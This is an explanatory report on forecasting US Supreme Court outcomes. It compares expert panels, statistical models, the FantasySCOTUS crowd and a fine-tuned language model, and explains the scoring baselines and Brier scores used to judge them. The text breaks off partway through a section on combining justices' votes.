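# Can language models forecast contested institutional decisions better than insiders?

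## What is being forecast, who counts as an insider, and how are forecasts scored?

Courts, regulators and governments make decisions that bind people who have no vote in them, and many of those people try to predict the outcome. A company may have to choose between paying a disputed charge and holding out, and a lawyer has to tell a client whether an appeal is worth the money. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) traces attempts to predict judges' votes by computation back to the 1940s and 1950s. The newest tools for such predictions are language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can read a legal file and answer questions about it.

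One such forecast concerned the US Supreme Court's ruling on President Trump's tariffs. Early in 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and the Court heard argument on 5 November 2025. Afterwards traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, lowered their estimate of the government's chances by 20 points to about 25 percent, according to Fox Business, in *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%*. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the law gives the president no power to impose tariffs.

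The traders favored the correct outcome. Could a language model have done better than they did, and better than the lawyers and officials who know the Court well? The answer depends on what is being forecast, who counts as an insider and how forecasts are scored.

### From petition to opinion

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of the cases it hears. A party that lost in a lower court, called the petitioner, files a petition asking the justices to review the decision. The side that won below is the respondent. The Supreme Court's *Visitor’s Guide to Oral Argument* reports that the Court receives 5,000 to 7,000 petitions a term and grants about 80. The Court has heard fewer cases in recent terms. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, counted 59 cases heard in October Term 2025 (OT2025), the working year that began in October 2025.

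The Supreme Court takes a case if at least four of its nine justices vote to hear it. The Court's *The Court and Its Procedures* estimates that the justices review about 130 petitions a week. To manage this, they rely on their law clerks, recent graduates who each work for one justice. Many justices join a "cert pool", in which their clerks divide up the petitions, write a short memorandum on each and recommend whether to accept it, according to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. The public sees the petition and the decision but not the memorandum.

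A merits case is one the Court agrees to hear in full and decide. Both sides then file written arguments, called briefs, and outsiders with an interest in the result may file their own. The briefs are public, as is the docket, the Court's dated log of filings. The docket for the tariff case, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), has 29 entries for outsiders' briefs on 24 October alone.

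The oral argument is also public. Each side normally gets half an hour, and the justices use most of it to ask questions. In the tariff case they allowed 80 minutes, with 40 for the government's lawyer and 20 each for the businesses and the states. Forecasters value the argument because it is the last time the public hears the justices discuss the case before the ruling.

The justices then meet in a conference that is "closed even to staff", according to the Supreme Court's guide. The Chief Justice speaks first, the others follow in order of seniority, and they vote in the same order. The vote is preliminary. If the Chief Justice is in the majority, he writes the opinion or assigns it to someone else on that side; otherwise the most senior justice in the majority does. The writer circulates drafts, colleagues ask for changes, and at least five justices must sign on before there is an opinion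 of the Court. On rare occasions, according to the U.S. Courts account, a justice switches sides after reading the drafts, and the dissent becomes the majority.

Outsiders don't know when the Supreme Court will rule on a case, except that it will be before the summer recess. On the usual calendar, the justices would have discussed the tariff case on Friday 7 November, two days after the argument. They announced the judgment 105 days after that date, and the docket has no entries between the argument and the judgment. For those fifteen weeks an answer of some sort probably existed, and only the justices and their staff were in a position to know it. The Supreme Court Historical Society, in *Educational Resources*, finds it paradoxical that a court with so secret a conference is otherwise among the most open government bodies. This combination makes the Court interesting to forecast, because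 outsiders can see nearly everything that goes into a decision except the justices' deliberations.

### What counts as the outcome

Most forecasts predict whether a court will affirm (uphold) or reverse (overturn) the lower court's decision. Stiglitz follows earlier researchers in classifying every vote as one or the other.

The tariff ruling fits them badly. The Court had joined two cases that raised the same question, and the lower court in each had ruled against the tariffs. In the case brought by the firm V.O.S. Selections and others, the justices affirmed the appeals court's ruling. In the Learning Resources case, they vacated (wiped out) the trial judge's judgment and ordered the judge to dismiss the suit because it belonged in the specialist trade court. A scorer who counts "vacated" as "reverse" would record one affirmance and one reversal for what was, in substance, a single defeat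 for the president's reading of the law. The Kalshi traders avoided this problem by betting on whether the Court would side with the president.

Neither version covers the reasoning, which is often what lawyers most want to know. Six justices agreed on the result, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic significance must point to clear permission from Congress. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A forecast of "government loses" would have been right but would not have shown how the Court will treat the next claim of emergency power.

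### Three kinds of insider, and a crowd

An insider is someone professionally close to the institution. This includes at least three kinds of people, and a forecaster may beat some of them but have no chance of beating others.

An outside expert is a law professor, an appellate lawyer with no part in the case, or a reporter who covers the Court. These experts know the earlier opinions and the justices' habits, but they work from the same public record as everybody else, so comparing them with a language model is a fair test of which reads that record better. Experienced observers do misread it. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about warrants that let police collect location data from phones near a crime scene. After the argument, the Associated Press reported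 that the justices seemed inclined to let the practice continue and had not been receptive to Chatrie's constitutional challenge. They ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search, which was the basis of that challenge.

Advocates work on a case for months. In the tariff argument, they were D. John Sauer for the government, Neal Katyal for the businesses and Benjamin Gutman for the states. Advocates know the weak points in their own side's position better than any professor does, but they are not in the room when the justices deliberate. Their public remarks are poor evidence of what they expect, because they want to win and have every reason to sound confident. They give their frank estimates to clients in confidence. As a result, advocates are the hardest of these groups to compare with a model.

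The people with private knowledge of the decision are the justices, their clerks, and the staff who handle the drafts. Before the conference, even a justice knows only their own vote for certain, and perhaps not even that, because some justices are still uncommitted after discussing a case with their clerks, according to the U.S. Courts account. After the conference, no reader of public documents can expect to match someone who has seen the vote, so comparing their forecasts would mostly measure access rather than judgment.

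Another type of rival is the crowd forecast, which combines the predictions of many people who follow the Court, such as the players of FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which people guess each justice's vote. Most members of a crowd know less than a good outside expert, but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. Stiglitz points out that a crowd can also draw on press commentary and the political mood, revise its guesses until just before the ruling, and watch the calendar, because unanimous decisions tend to come out sooner than divided ones. A betting market is a crowd with money at stake, but some of its traders may have inside information. If a clerk's friend is trading, the price will reflect a little of what the clerk knows.

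Those late revisions can be large. Kalshi's price moved 20 points on a single argument, so it is unfair to compare a model that reads only the briefs with a crowd that votes in June. A fair comparison uses forecasts made at the same time from the same material, and published studies do not always do this.

### Why the remaining cases are hard

Most legal disputes never reach the Supreme Court, and the ones that do are an unrepresentative sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation in 1984. Suppose a company sues for $1 million, and each side would have to spend $50,000 to continue the case. If both sides think the company has a 90 percent chance of winning, the company expects to gain $850,000 after costs by continuing, and the defendant expects to lose $950,000. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off, so they settle.

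They go on fighting only if they disagree about the odds. Write *p* for the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chances, *q* for the defendant's estimate of the same thing, *J* for the sum at stake and *c* for each side's costs. The plaintiff will take no less than *pJ* − *c*, and the defendant will pay no more than *qJ* + *c*. There is no room for a deal when

(*p* − *q*) × *J* > 2*c*.

In the example, the company has to be more than 10 percentage points more optimistic than the defendant. Two competent lawyers seldom differ by that much when the law plainly favors one side, but they often do when the case is close. Clear cases therefore drop out, and those that reach a judgment should be roughly even bets.

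The argument holds only if both sides can predict reasonably well and have about the same amount to lose. Stiglitz notes that a criminal defendant facing prison will pursue a long shot that a business would abandon, while the prosecutor risks only a lost case. A government defending a signature policy, as in the tariff litigation, also has little room to settle.

Cases that reach the Supreme Court pass through a second filter. The justices take about one petition in a hundred, and they have little reason to hear a case just to confirm a decision they think is correct. They mostly choose decisions they doubt, which raises the odds of reversal above even.

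Evidence for this account is decent but indirect. Older tests looked at how often plaintiffs win, but a win rate of 50 percent is weak support because half the cases might have been certain wins and half certain losses. Stiglitz instead used the probabilities a model gave for the OT2024 cases before the rulings. They averaged about 65 percent for reversal, with few near zero or 100. The theory predicts this pattern once one allows for the justices' choice of cases, but a poorly informed forecaster would produce roughly the same pattern, since someone who knew only that the Court usually reverses would put every case near the average.

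Selection is only one reason the Court's decisions are hard to predict. The lower courts have usually split or struggled over the questions it takes, often because two valid rules support opposite outcomes. The justices influence one another, and a vote can depend on what a colleague intends to do. The Court's membership and the political climate change from year to year, so past cases are an uncertain guide, and fewer than 60 new cases a term provide little to learn from. The Court also partly makes the law it applies, so knowing the existing law helps only to a limited extent. Cases that are hard to predict can still end in agreement. In Stiglitz's data, 23 of the 56 cases from OT2024 were decided 9–0.

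### The score of a rule that reads nothing

The Court's selection of cases complicates scoring. In Stiglitz's data for OT2024, the Court reversed in 41 cases and affirmed in 15, so always predicting "reverse" would have been right 73 percent of the time. Any claim about forecasting skill should first be compared with this always-reverse baseline. A forecaster with 75 percent accuracy on that term would have beaten it by one case.

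The baseline depends on the year and on how cases are counted. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* covers a wider set of OT2024 decisions and lists 47 reversals and 16 affirmances, a reversal rate of 74.6 percent, compared with an average of 71.4 percent since 2007. Feldman puts petitioners' historical win rate at 66 percent or more. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reported that the justices found fault with the appeals courts less often in OT2025 than in the preceding terms, so the baseline should have been lower that year.

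In other courts, the best simple guess is that the judges will affirm rather than reverse. A table from the U.S. Courts for the year to September 2025 covers 572 appeals that the First Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Boston, decided on the merits. The court affirmed 428 of them, or 75 percent, and the official reversal rate was 14.4 percent. An appeals court has to take the cases that come to it, including weak ones. A high accuracy figure for forecasts of such a court's decisions means very little unless the reader also knows how often the court affirms.

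The always-reverse rule is right on all 41 reversals and wrong on all 15 affirmances, so the affirmances are where a forecaster can show some understanding of the cases.

### Accuracy, Brier score and calibration

Case-level accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecaster named the right winner. Vote-level accuracy is the share of individual justices' votes that the forecaster got right. Feldman stresses that the two can differ, because the outcome of a case depends on whichever votes complete the majority. In the tariff case, for example, the government lost 6–3, with Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissenting. A forecaster who expected the government to win 5–4, with Roberts and Barrett joining those three, would have got seven of the nine votes right (78 percent) but the winner wrong. One who expected the government to lose 9–0 would have got only six votes right (67 percent) but named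 the right winner. The always-reverse rule also scores differently on the two measures. In OT2024 it got 73 percent of cases right but only 65 percent of votes, since dissenters in a reversal usually vote to affirm.

Both measures throw away confidence. Someone who says "reverse, 51 percent" and someone who says "reverse, 99 percent" get the same mark. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, repairs this. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that number and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

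Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, *o* is the outcome and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical set of ten cases, the Court reverses seven. Anna gives every case a 90 percent chance of reversal, and Ben gives every case 70 percent. Both predict reversal every time, so both are 70 percent accurate. Anna's squared error is 0.01 on each reversal and 0.81 on each affirmance, and the average over the ten cases, her Brier score, is 0.25. Ben's errors are 0.09 and 0.49, for a score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, and Anna's is worse because she was more confident in the three cases that both got wrong.

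Ben is also perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70 percent of the events rated at 70 percent should occur. Anna's 90 percent events occurred 70 percent of the time, so she was overconfident. But Ben has only given the base rate, the frequency of reversal in comparable cases, so his forecasts don't show which cases the Court will reverse. Another forecaster, Carla, gives four cases a 100 percent chance of reversal and the other six 50 percent. The Court reverses all of the first four and three of the other six.

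| Forecaster | Stated chance of reversal | Right calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% in all ten cases | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70% in all ten cases | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Carla | 100% in four cases, 50% in six | 7 of 10 (taking her even bets as "reverse") | 0.15 |

Carla is as well calibrated as Ben but much more useful to a client, because she can separate the settled cases from the open ones.

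Stiglitz compares the model's Brier score on votes with that of a rule that predicts reversal with complete certainty, which gets 0.35. That rule is easy to beat because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. A fairer baseline would give every vote in OT2024 the base rate of 65 percent, which would get about 0.23. For cases, predicting reversal with certainty gets 0.27 and a flat 73 percent gets 0.20. Using Ballotpedia's average since 2007 as the forecast would also have got 0.20, so a Brier score on Supreme Court cases begins to show skill only below that.

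Researchers also measure calibration directly. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Measuring it requires many forecasts. Stiglitz could use ten bins for about 500 votes, but judged that the 56 cases could support at most three.

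A single term has too few cases to measure a forecaster's accuracy precisely. With 56 cases, each is worth 1.8 percentage points, so a five-point lead is three cases. Luck alone would put a forecaster with a true success rate of 75 percent anywhere between about 64 and 86 percent in nineteen terms out of twenty. Scoring individual votes gives nine times as many predictions, but the nine votes in a case are far from independent tests, because a forecaster who misjudges what the case is really about will probably get most of them wrong.

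## Did statistical models beat legal experts before language models?

A statistical model beat legal experts in the best-known contest, which covered the Supreme Court's argued cases in October Term 2002. Two political scientists, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, and two law professors, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, compared forecasts from a model that used six facts about each case with forecasts from a panel of 83 legal experts. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) reported that the model predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59.1 percent. The gap is large, but its size depends a good deal on how one counts the experts.

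### Six facts and eleven trees

Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, chose facts that anyone could record before the oral argument, without legal training:

- the regional appeals court, or circuit, that the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or the United States
- the type of respondent
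- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

No theory of judging dictated this list. The facts were easy to obtain, and a link with the justices' votes seemed plausible.

The model turned them into forecasts using classification trees. A classification tree is a branching series of questions, which a computer builds by finding the splits that best separate past outcomes. The researchers built eleven trees from 628 past cases, all decided by the same nine justices, who had sat together since 1994. The first two trees predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal or unanimously conservative. If exactly one of them came out positive, that was the forecast. Otherwise, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority gave the outcome. The trees predicted liberal or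 conservative votes, which the researchers then converted into votes to affirm or reverse. For example, a liberal vote on a conservative lower-court ruling became a vote to reverse.

Some trees used a colleague's predicted vote. In the tree for Justice Souter that MIT OpenCourseWare uses in teaching, his predicted vote mostly follows Justice Ginsburg's. Justice O'Connor's tree began with the direction of the lower court's ruling and predicted that she would vote to reverse if that ruling was liberal.

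Two cases from that term show how coarse the model was. *Grutter v. Bollinger* and *Gratz v. Bollinger* both challenged the University of Michigan's use of race in admissions, the first at its law school and the second in its undergraduate college. The facts the model used were the same in both cases, so the tree predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. O'Connor did so in *Gratz* but voted to uphold the law school's program in *Grutter*. The two admissions systems differed in ways that a lawyer could find in the briefs but that the model's variables could not capture.

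The experts could use everything the model ignored. The researchers looked for them much as a client would, by reading their work, checking their experience and asking colleagues, and recruited 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. The experts were outsiders working from the public record, although 38 had once clerked for a justice. The Supreme Court Forecasting Project's website described a plan to assign three specialists to each case and no more than three cases to each specialist, all in the specialist's own field. Experts on the same case did not confer. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult anything else they liked. Before oral argument, they predicted whether the Court and each justice would affirm or reverse.

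The design was fair in the most important respect, since both sides forecast at the same stage, but it was less fair in others. The experts were volunteers, and the researchers kept each person's forecasts confidential, so no reputation was at stake. An appellate lawyer advising a paying client may well take more care. A programming error also garbled the model's forecasts when the researchers first posted them online. The error was in the step that applied the trees, not in the trees themselves, but the published score of 75 percent is for corrected forecasts that differ slightly from the ones first posted.

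### Counting the experts

The Court heard argument in 76 cases that term, and the researchers scored 68. They left out three that the justices dismissed without an opinion, two that ended in a tie and three whose outcomes they could not code as affirm or reverse. The model was right in 51 of the 68 cases (75%). The experts made 171 forecasts, about two and a half per case, and 101 of them (59%) were right. If the model and the experts had been equally accurate, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in forty.

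The model clearly beat individual experts. But someone who consults three specialists would normally go with the majority, and Martin and colleagues also scored the majority's predictions. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. In the remaining seven, only two experts had answered and they disagreed. Counting those seven as failures gives the panel 58.8 percent, and leaving them out gives 65.6 percent, which Stiglitz quotes as 66 percent for pooled experts. A third method, which assumes that a missing expert would have broken each tie with the panel's usual accuracy, gives 64.7 percent. By that measure, the model's lead over the panel could easily be due to chance.

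A modest gain from pooling is about what arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three experts are each right 59.1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 63.5 percent of the time. The gain is small because each expert is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

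### How votes can tie when cases do not

The model and the experts predicted individual votes about equally well. The model got 400 of 600 right (66.7 percent) and the experts 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9 percent), but the experts' mistakes more often led them to predict the wrong outcome for the case.

In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a technical dispute over whether an employer could move a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court, the justices voted 9–0 to affirm. All three experts predicted a unanimous vote to affirm. The model predicted a 5–4 reversal and got only four votes right, which put the experts ahead by five votes and one case. Suppose the two forecasts then differed only on Justice O'Connor in five closely divided cases, her vote decided each one, and the model was right about her every time. The model would gain five votes and five cases. Over all six cases, the two would be tied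 on votes, but the model would be four cases ahead.

The pattern was similar over the whole term. Justice O'Connor sat near the middle of a divided Court, and the experts predicted O'Connor's votes less accurately than any other justice's and much less accurately than the model did. The model also did significantly better on Justice Kennedy and Chief Justice Rehnquist. Its advantage was in predicting the five more conservative justices, who made up a majority of the Court.

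The experts were most accurate on the justices at the ideological extremes and least accurate on those in the center. Martin and colleagues connect this with the attitudinal model, the theory that judges vote mainly by their policy preferences. The theory gives a firm prediction for a committed liberal or conservative but helps little with a justice in between. Martin and colleagues think the experts partly accepted this theory, which is consistent with the experts' survey answers. In two-thirds of the responses, the expert rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important to the forecast.

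Most of the experts thought that three of the model's six facts, the circuit and the identities of the two parties, did not matter. They relied heavily on the Court's earlier opinions, usually a few leading ones, as lawyers learn to do. The model gave all 628 past cases equal weight and did not use the justices' stated reasons. Martin and colleagues suspect that this broad view gave the model its advantage. That is plausible, but the two methods differed in too many ways for the contest to isolate the cause.

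Legal knowledge did help in some areas. The experts did significantly better than the model in "judicial power" cases, like *Breuer*, which mostly concern narrow procedural questions and have little political charge. The model did particularly well in cases about economic activity. But there were only eight judicial power cases and sixteen economic ones, so reclassifying a few could change these results. The researchers also warned that another term with other experts might have produced a different outcome.

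### Two centuries of decisions

The 2002 model was based on the voting habits of nine particular justices, so it became obsolete when the Court's membership changed in 2005. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tried to build an algorithm, later nicknamed {Marshall+}, that would work for any set of justices in any year.

*The Next Evolution of SCOTUS Predictions* (Blackman, 2014) describes the first version of their algorithm, which correctly predicted 69.7 percent of about 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013. Its yearly accuracy ranged from about 60 to 80 percent. Like the experts of 2002, it had trouble with justices near the center. It also had trouble predicting affirmances, and in some years it identified fewer than a quarter of them. The Court had affirmed in 34.1 percent of its argued cases since 1953, so always predicting reversal would have been right about 66 percent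 of the time. The algorithm used more than ninety variables and a good deal of computing to improve on that by about four percentage points.

The version that later researchers cite covers a much longer period. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used a random forest, which grows many decision trees on different random samples of the data and averages their answers. A single tree may fit a chance pattern in its sample, but the average over many trees is steadier. The data came from the Supreme Court Database, in which scholars have coded the Court's decisions by hand, back to 1791. The model used far more than six facts. For each justice, it tracked the past rate of votes to reverse, the rate of dissent, the general political leaning, and the distance between that leaning and the ruling under review. It also counted the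 time since the argument, which crowds can use too.

A model tested on past cases can accidentally use information that was not available before they were decided. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues forecast one term at a time, training the algorithm only on earlier terms. After each term, they added its votes to the training data and grew five more trees. Whenever a justice joined or left the Court, they started a new forest. For the terms from 1816 to 2015, the algorithm correctly predicted 70.2 percent of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9 percent of more than 240,000 votes.

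These figures resemble the scores from 2002, but the baseline is quite different. For most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, so always predicting reversal would have been right only about 40 percent of the time over the full period. Katz and colleagues therefore also tested the algorithm against a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten years. The rule got 67.5 percent of cases right, 2.7 points behind the algorithm. They chose ten years after seeing which length worked best on the same data, which favors the rule, so the algorithm's real advantage was probably a little larger. Over the past century the advantage was nearly five points.

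The algorithm did less well in recent decades. The Court reversed in 63 percent of its cases from about 1980 to 2015, so always predicting reversal would have beaten the individual experts of 2002 if their term was typical. After John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the algorithm lost ground to both the always-reverse rule and the ten-year rule. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed in some lasting way or the algorithm was having a bad run. Either way, its recent record was more relevant to forecasting the Court of 2015 than its average since 1816.

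### Why a random test can flatter a model

Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen raised the reported accuracy again in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees* (2019). Boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them in sequence, each designed to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their model added information about what the justices said at oral argument and reached 74 percent accuracy on cases from 2005 to 2015, according to Stiglitz.

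Their test was easier than the one Katz and colleagues used. They shuffled all the cases, trained the model on one part and tested it on the rest. This is standard practice in most fields, but at the Supreme Court it puts cases from the same term into both parts, and those cases share the same justices, in the same mood, and the same administration. Suppose that in one term the justices lose patience with federal agencies and rule against them in eight cases out of ten. A random shuffle might put seven of the ten into the training data and three into the test. The model can learn the new attitude from the seven and use it to predict the three. A person forecasting in October, before any of the ten has been decided, can't do that.

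Stiglitz treats this as a form of leakage, in which information about the outcome improperly reaches the model. Leakage is a risk here, not a proven flaw, and most of the model's 74 percent score may be legitimate. Still, the score is not directly comparable with results from tests that use only information available before each decision. The gain over always predicting a win for the petitioner was not dramatic either, since petitioners won about two-thirds of the cases in the Roberts years. CourtCast, a program from the same period that used only the justices' words to each lawyer at argument, scored 70 percent when petitioners were winning 68 percent, according to the ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes*.

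### The crowd

By then, the strongest published results came from large groups of people. Blackman founded FantasySCOTUS in 2009. Players need no legal training, and the first prize has ranged from a golden gavel to $10,000.

The league's early results were respectable but not remarkable. *My New Article* (Blackman 2011) compares its OT2009 season with the 2002 contest. The players Blackman classed as experts got 64.7 percent of cases right, compared with 59.1 percent for the law professors and appellate lawyers in 2002, but the difference was not statistically significant. The top three players averaged 75.7 percent, just above the 2002 model. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the players and the model forecast different terms, and Blackman picked the three players after the season had ended. In a league of 5,000 members, some will score high through luck, whereas the 2002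 model was not picked from a large field.

Better evidence came later, in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017). The paper analyzed 636,859 votes predicted by 7,284 people on 425 cases, over six terms of play from October Term 2011 to October Term 2016. The typical player stayed for one term and predicted only some of its cases, and just six people played in all six terms.

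With a crowd that changes so much, a forecaster has to decide whose predictions to count. The forecaster can include everybody, only players who have predicted some minimum number of cases, or only those with the best records so far. The researchers tested more than 275,000 such methods, using only information available before each decision. Crowds beat the always-reverse rule across a wide range of methods, and the best method was right in 80.8 percent of cases. That figure overstates the accuracy a forecaster could have expected, since nobody in 2011 could have known which method would do best. The finding that crowds in general beat the rule does not depend on picking the best method.

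If 101 people were each right 59.1 percent of the time, like the experts of 2002, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 97 percent of the time. Real crowds are far less accurate because their members make the same mistakes, partly because they read the same news. Blackman found that the players' predictions in OT2009 correlated with media coverage of the cases.

More recent seasons have stayed in the same range. The crowd got 81 percent of cases right in OT2021, 75 percent in OT2022 and 83.05 percent in OT2023, according to *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, on the same blog, reports that the crowd got 76.36 percent right in OT2024, or 42 of 55 cases. An eight-point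 change between years is only four or five cases, so these numbers don't show a trend.

The league's winners are not always lawyers. Muzyka, the OT2024 champion, was a Russian master's student in political science in London who had followed the Court closely for a few years and relied mainly on the oral arguments. Muzyka found technical cases about the wording of statutes harder than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often seemed undecided in the technical cases. Kelly won in both OT2022 and OT2023, and in OT2023 began forecasting every case before the argument and revising the forecast afterwards if necessary. Before the argument, Kelly's forecasts were least accurate for Justice Gorsuch's votes, but after it they were most accurate for his.

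The 2002 experts did not have that second chance. The crowd's lead of about twenty points over those individual experts therefore reflects at least two advantages, more people and more time, and the published results do not show how much each contributed.

### What insiders think of their own accuracy

Professional court-watchers' estimates of their own accuracy are higher than the 2002 contest would suggest. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, guessed in 2004 that her predictions were right 75 percent of the time in the cases she wrote about. Her successor, Adam Liptak, said his own rate was "a little better" than hers, whatever hers was. The ABA Journal also quotes Carter Phillips, who often argues before the Court and suspects he is right about 90 percent of the time, at least in cases he has argued.

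These figures are recollections, because nobody kept a record of the forecasts. People remember their successes, and Greenhouse's figure covers only the cases she chose to write about, which are unlikely to be a fair sample of the term. Phillips's estimate is still interesting because the public rarely hears an advocate's frank expectations. If it were accurate, it would put an advocate in the case well ahead of any model or crowd described so far. A list of his forecasts, written down before each ruling, would settle the question, but without one the 90 percent estimate is weak evidence.

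Liptak was unimpressed by the competition from computers. He said you could get to 70 percent accuracy "with your eyes closed" by relying on two well-known facts, that the petitioner usually wins and that the side asked more questions at argument usually loses.

### The old models on a recent term

All the scores so far come from different terms, and some terms are easier to predict than others. Stiglitz therefore reran the older algorithms on OT2024 as a benchmark for the language model he was introducing. He had the researchers' own code for the random forest and trained it on about 80,000 votes since 1946. The 2002 model needed more changes because it assumes a stable set of justices, and the current nine had sat together for only two terms before OT2024. Trained on those two terms, it got 70 percent of cases right. Stiglitz then trained it on every term since Justice Kagan joined the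 Court in 2010 and dropped the links between justices' votes, which improved it slightly.

| Forecaster | Period | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 model, original | OT2002 | 67% | 75% |
| 2002 model, adapted and rerun | OT2024 | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, original | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% |
| Random forest, rerun | OT2024 | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, rerun with only what was known at argument | OT2024 | 68% | 73% |
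| FantasySCOTUS crowd | OT2024 | about 80% | 76% |
| Always predict reversal | OT2024 | 65% | 73% |

Stiglitz's conclusion that crowds easily outclassed the older algorithms is plainly true of votes, where the crowd led by about twelve points. On case outcomes, the crowd beat the rerun random forest by one point, which is less than a single case, and beat the rule that uses no information about the case by about two cases. In 2002, too, people did better on votes than on outcomes compared with the statistical model.

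The algorithms improved even less on the always-reverse rule. They beat it by three points in predicting votes. In predicting case outcomes, the adapted 2002 model did slightly worse than the rule, and the random forest with its full set of variables beat it by one case out of 56. That advantage disappeared when Stiglitz removed the variables that become available only after the argument, such as how long the justices have been deliberating.

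## How accurate is a language model trained on the Supreme Court's own records?

Stiglitz compared the older algorithms with a general-purpose language model that he fine-tuned, or trained further, on past Supreme Court cases and the justices' votes in them. He calls it the Experience Model, after Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that the life of the law has been experience and not logic. On OT2024, which Stiglitz kept out of the training data, the model got 82 percent of cases right, compared with 76 percent for the FantasySCOTUS crowd. It got 74 percent of individual votes right, compared with 81 percent for the crowd.

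### From briefs to features

The older algorithms depended on the Supreme Court Database, which takes a team months to compile for each term. Stiglitz wanted to forecast a case as soon as the argument ended, so he used the raw documents: the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and from outsiders, and the transcript of the oral argument. He gathered them for about 1,000 merits cases, with about 9,000 votes, from OT2010, Justice Kagan's first term, through OT2024. Including older cases would have added examples, but those cases are less informative about how the present justices vote.

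He used a series of prompts to have leading general-purpose language models extract selected facts, or features, from the documents, and gave his model those rather than the full text. Briefs contain a lot that has no bearing on the outcome, and a model with only 1,000 cases to learn from can pick up on coincidences, such as a phrase that appeared in several winning briefs. Some features are traditional, such as the area of law and the court the case came from. Others come from the transcript, including how often each justice questioned each side, how friendly the questions were and who interrupted whom.

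Earlier algorithms lacked features describing the legal stakes, such as how the justices' choice of one rule over another would affect courts and agencies. Those features might have distinguished the two Michigan admissions cases, which had identical inputs in the 2002 model.

Stiglitz also kept some useful information out of the model. It gets no press commentary or crowd forecasts, and it can't use how long the justices have been deliberating because its forecast is final when the argument ends.

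### Training on fourteen terms

Stiglitz started with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta published the parameters in 2024, so anyone can download and modify the model. Retraining all of them would be expensive, so Stiglitz used low-rank adaptation, which leaves them unchanged and trains a much smaller set of corrections. The training took three to four hours on a single high-end chip.

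The model estimates the probability that a given justice will vote to reverse in a given case, and it is trained to match the votes the justices cast. Because the file for each case covers the whole bench, the model can learn links between justices. Stiglitz's example is that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse if Justice Sotomayor was critical of the respondent, even when he has said little at argument. Each forecast is the average of several runs of the model, each with a random part of its network switched off.

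Stiglitz trained the model on OT2010 through OT2023 and held out all of OT2024. This avoids the leakage that a random shuffle could cause and matches the position of someone forecasting in October. However, the test set is small, with only 56 cases, all from one political period.

Data quality mattered more than the finer details of training. Early on, Stiglitz found that a bug had garbled some of the training files, and fixing it raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, about the size of the model's lead over the crowd.

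### From nine votes to one result

Combining nine forecasts into one by counting the justices who are more likely than not to reverse discards information about how likely each vote is. Suppose four justices each have a 95 percent chance of voting to reverse and the other five each have a 45 percent chance. Counting gives a 5–4 affirmance. But if the votes are independent, the probability of reversal is about 91 percent, because when the first four vote as expected, reversal needs only one of the other five.

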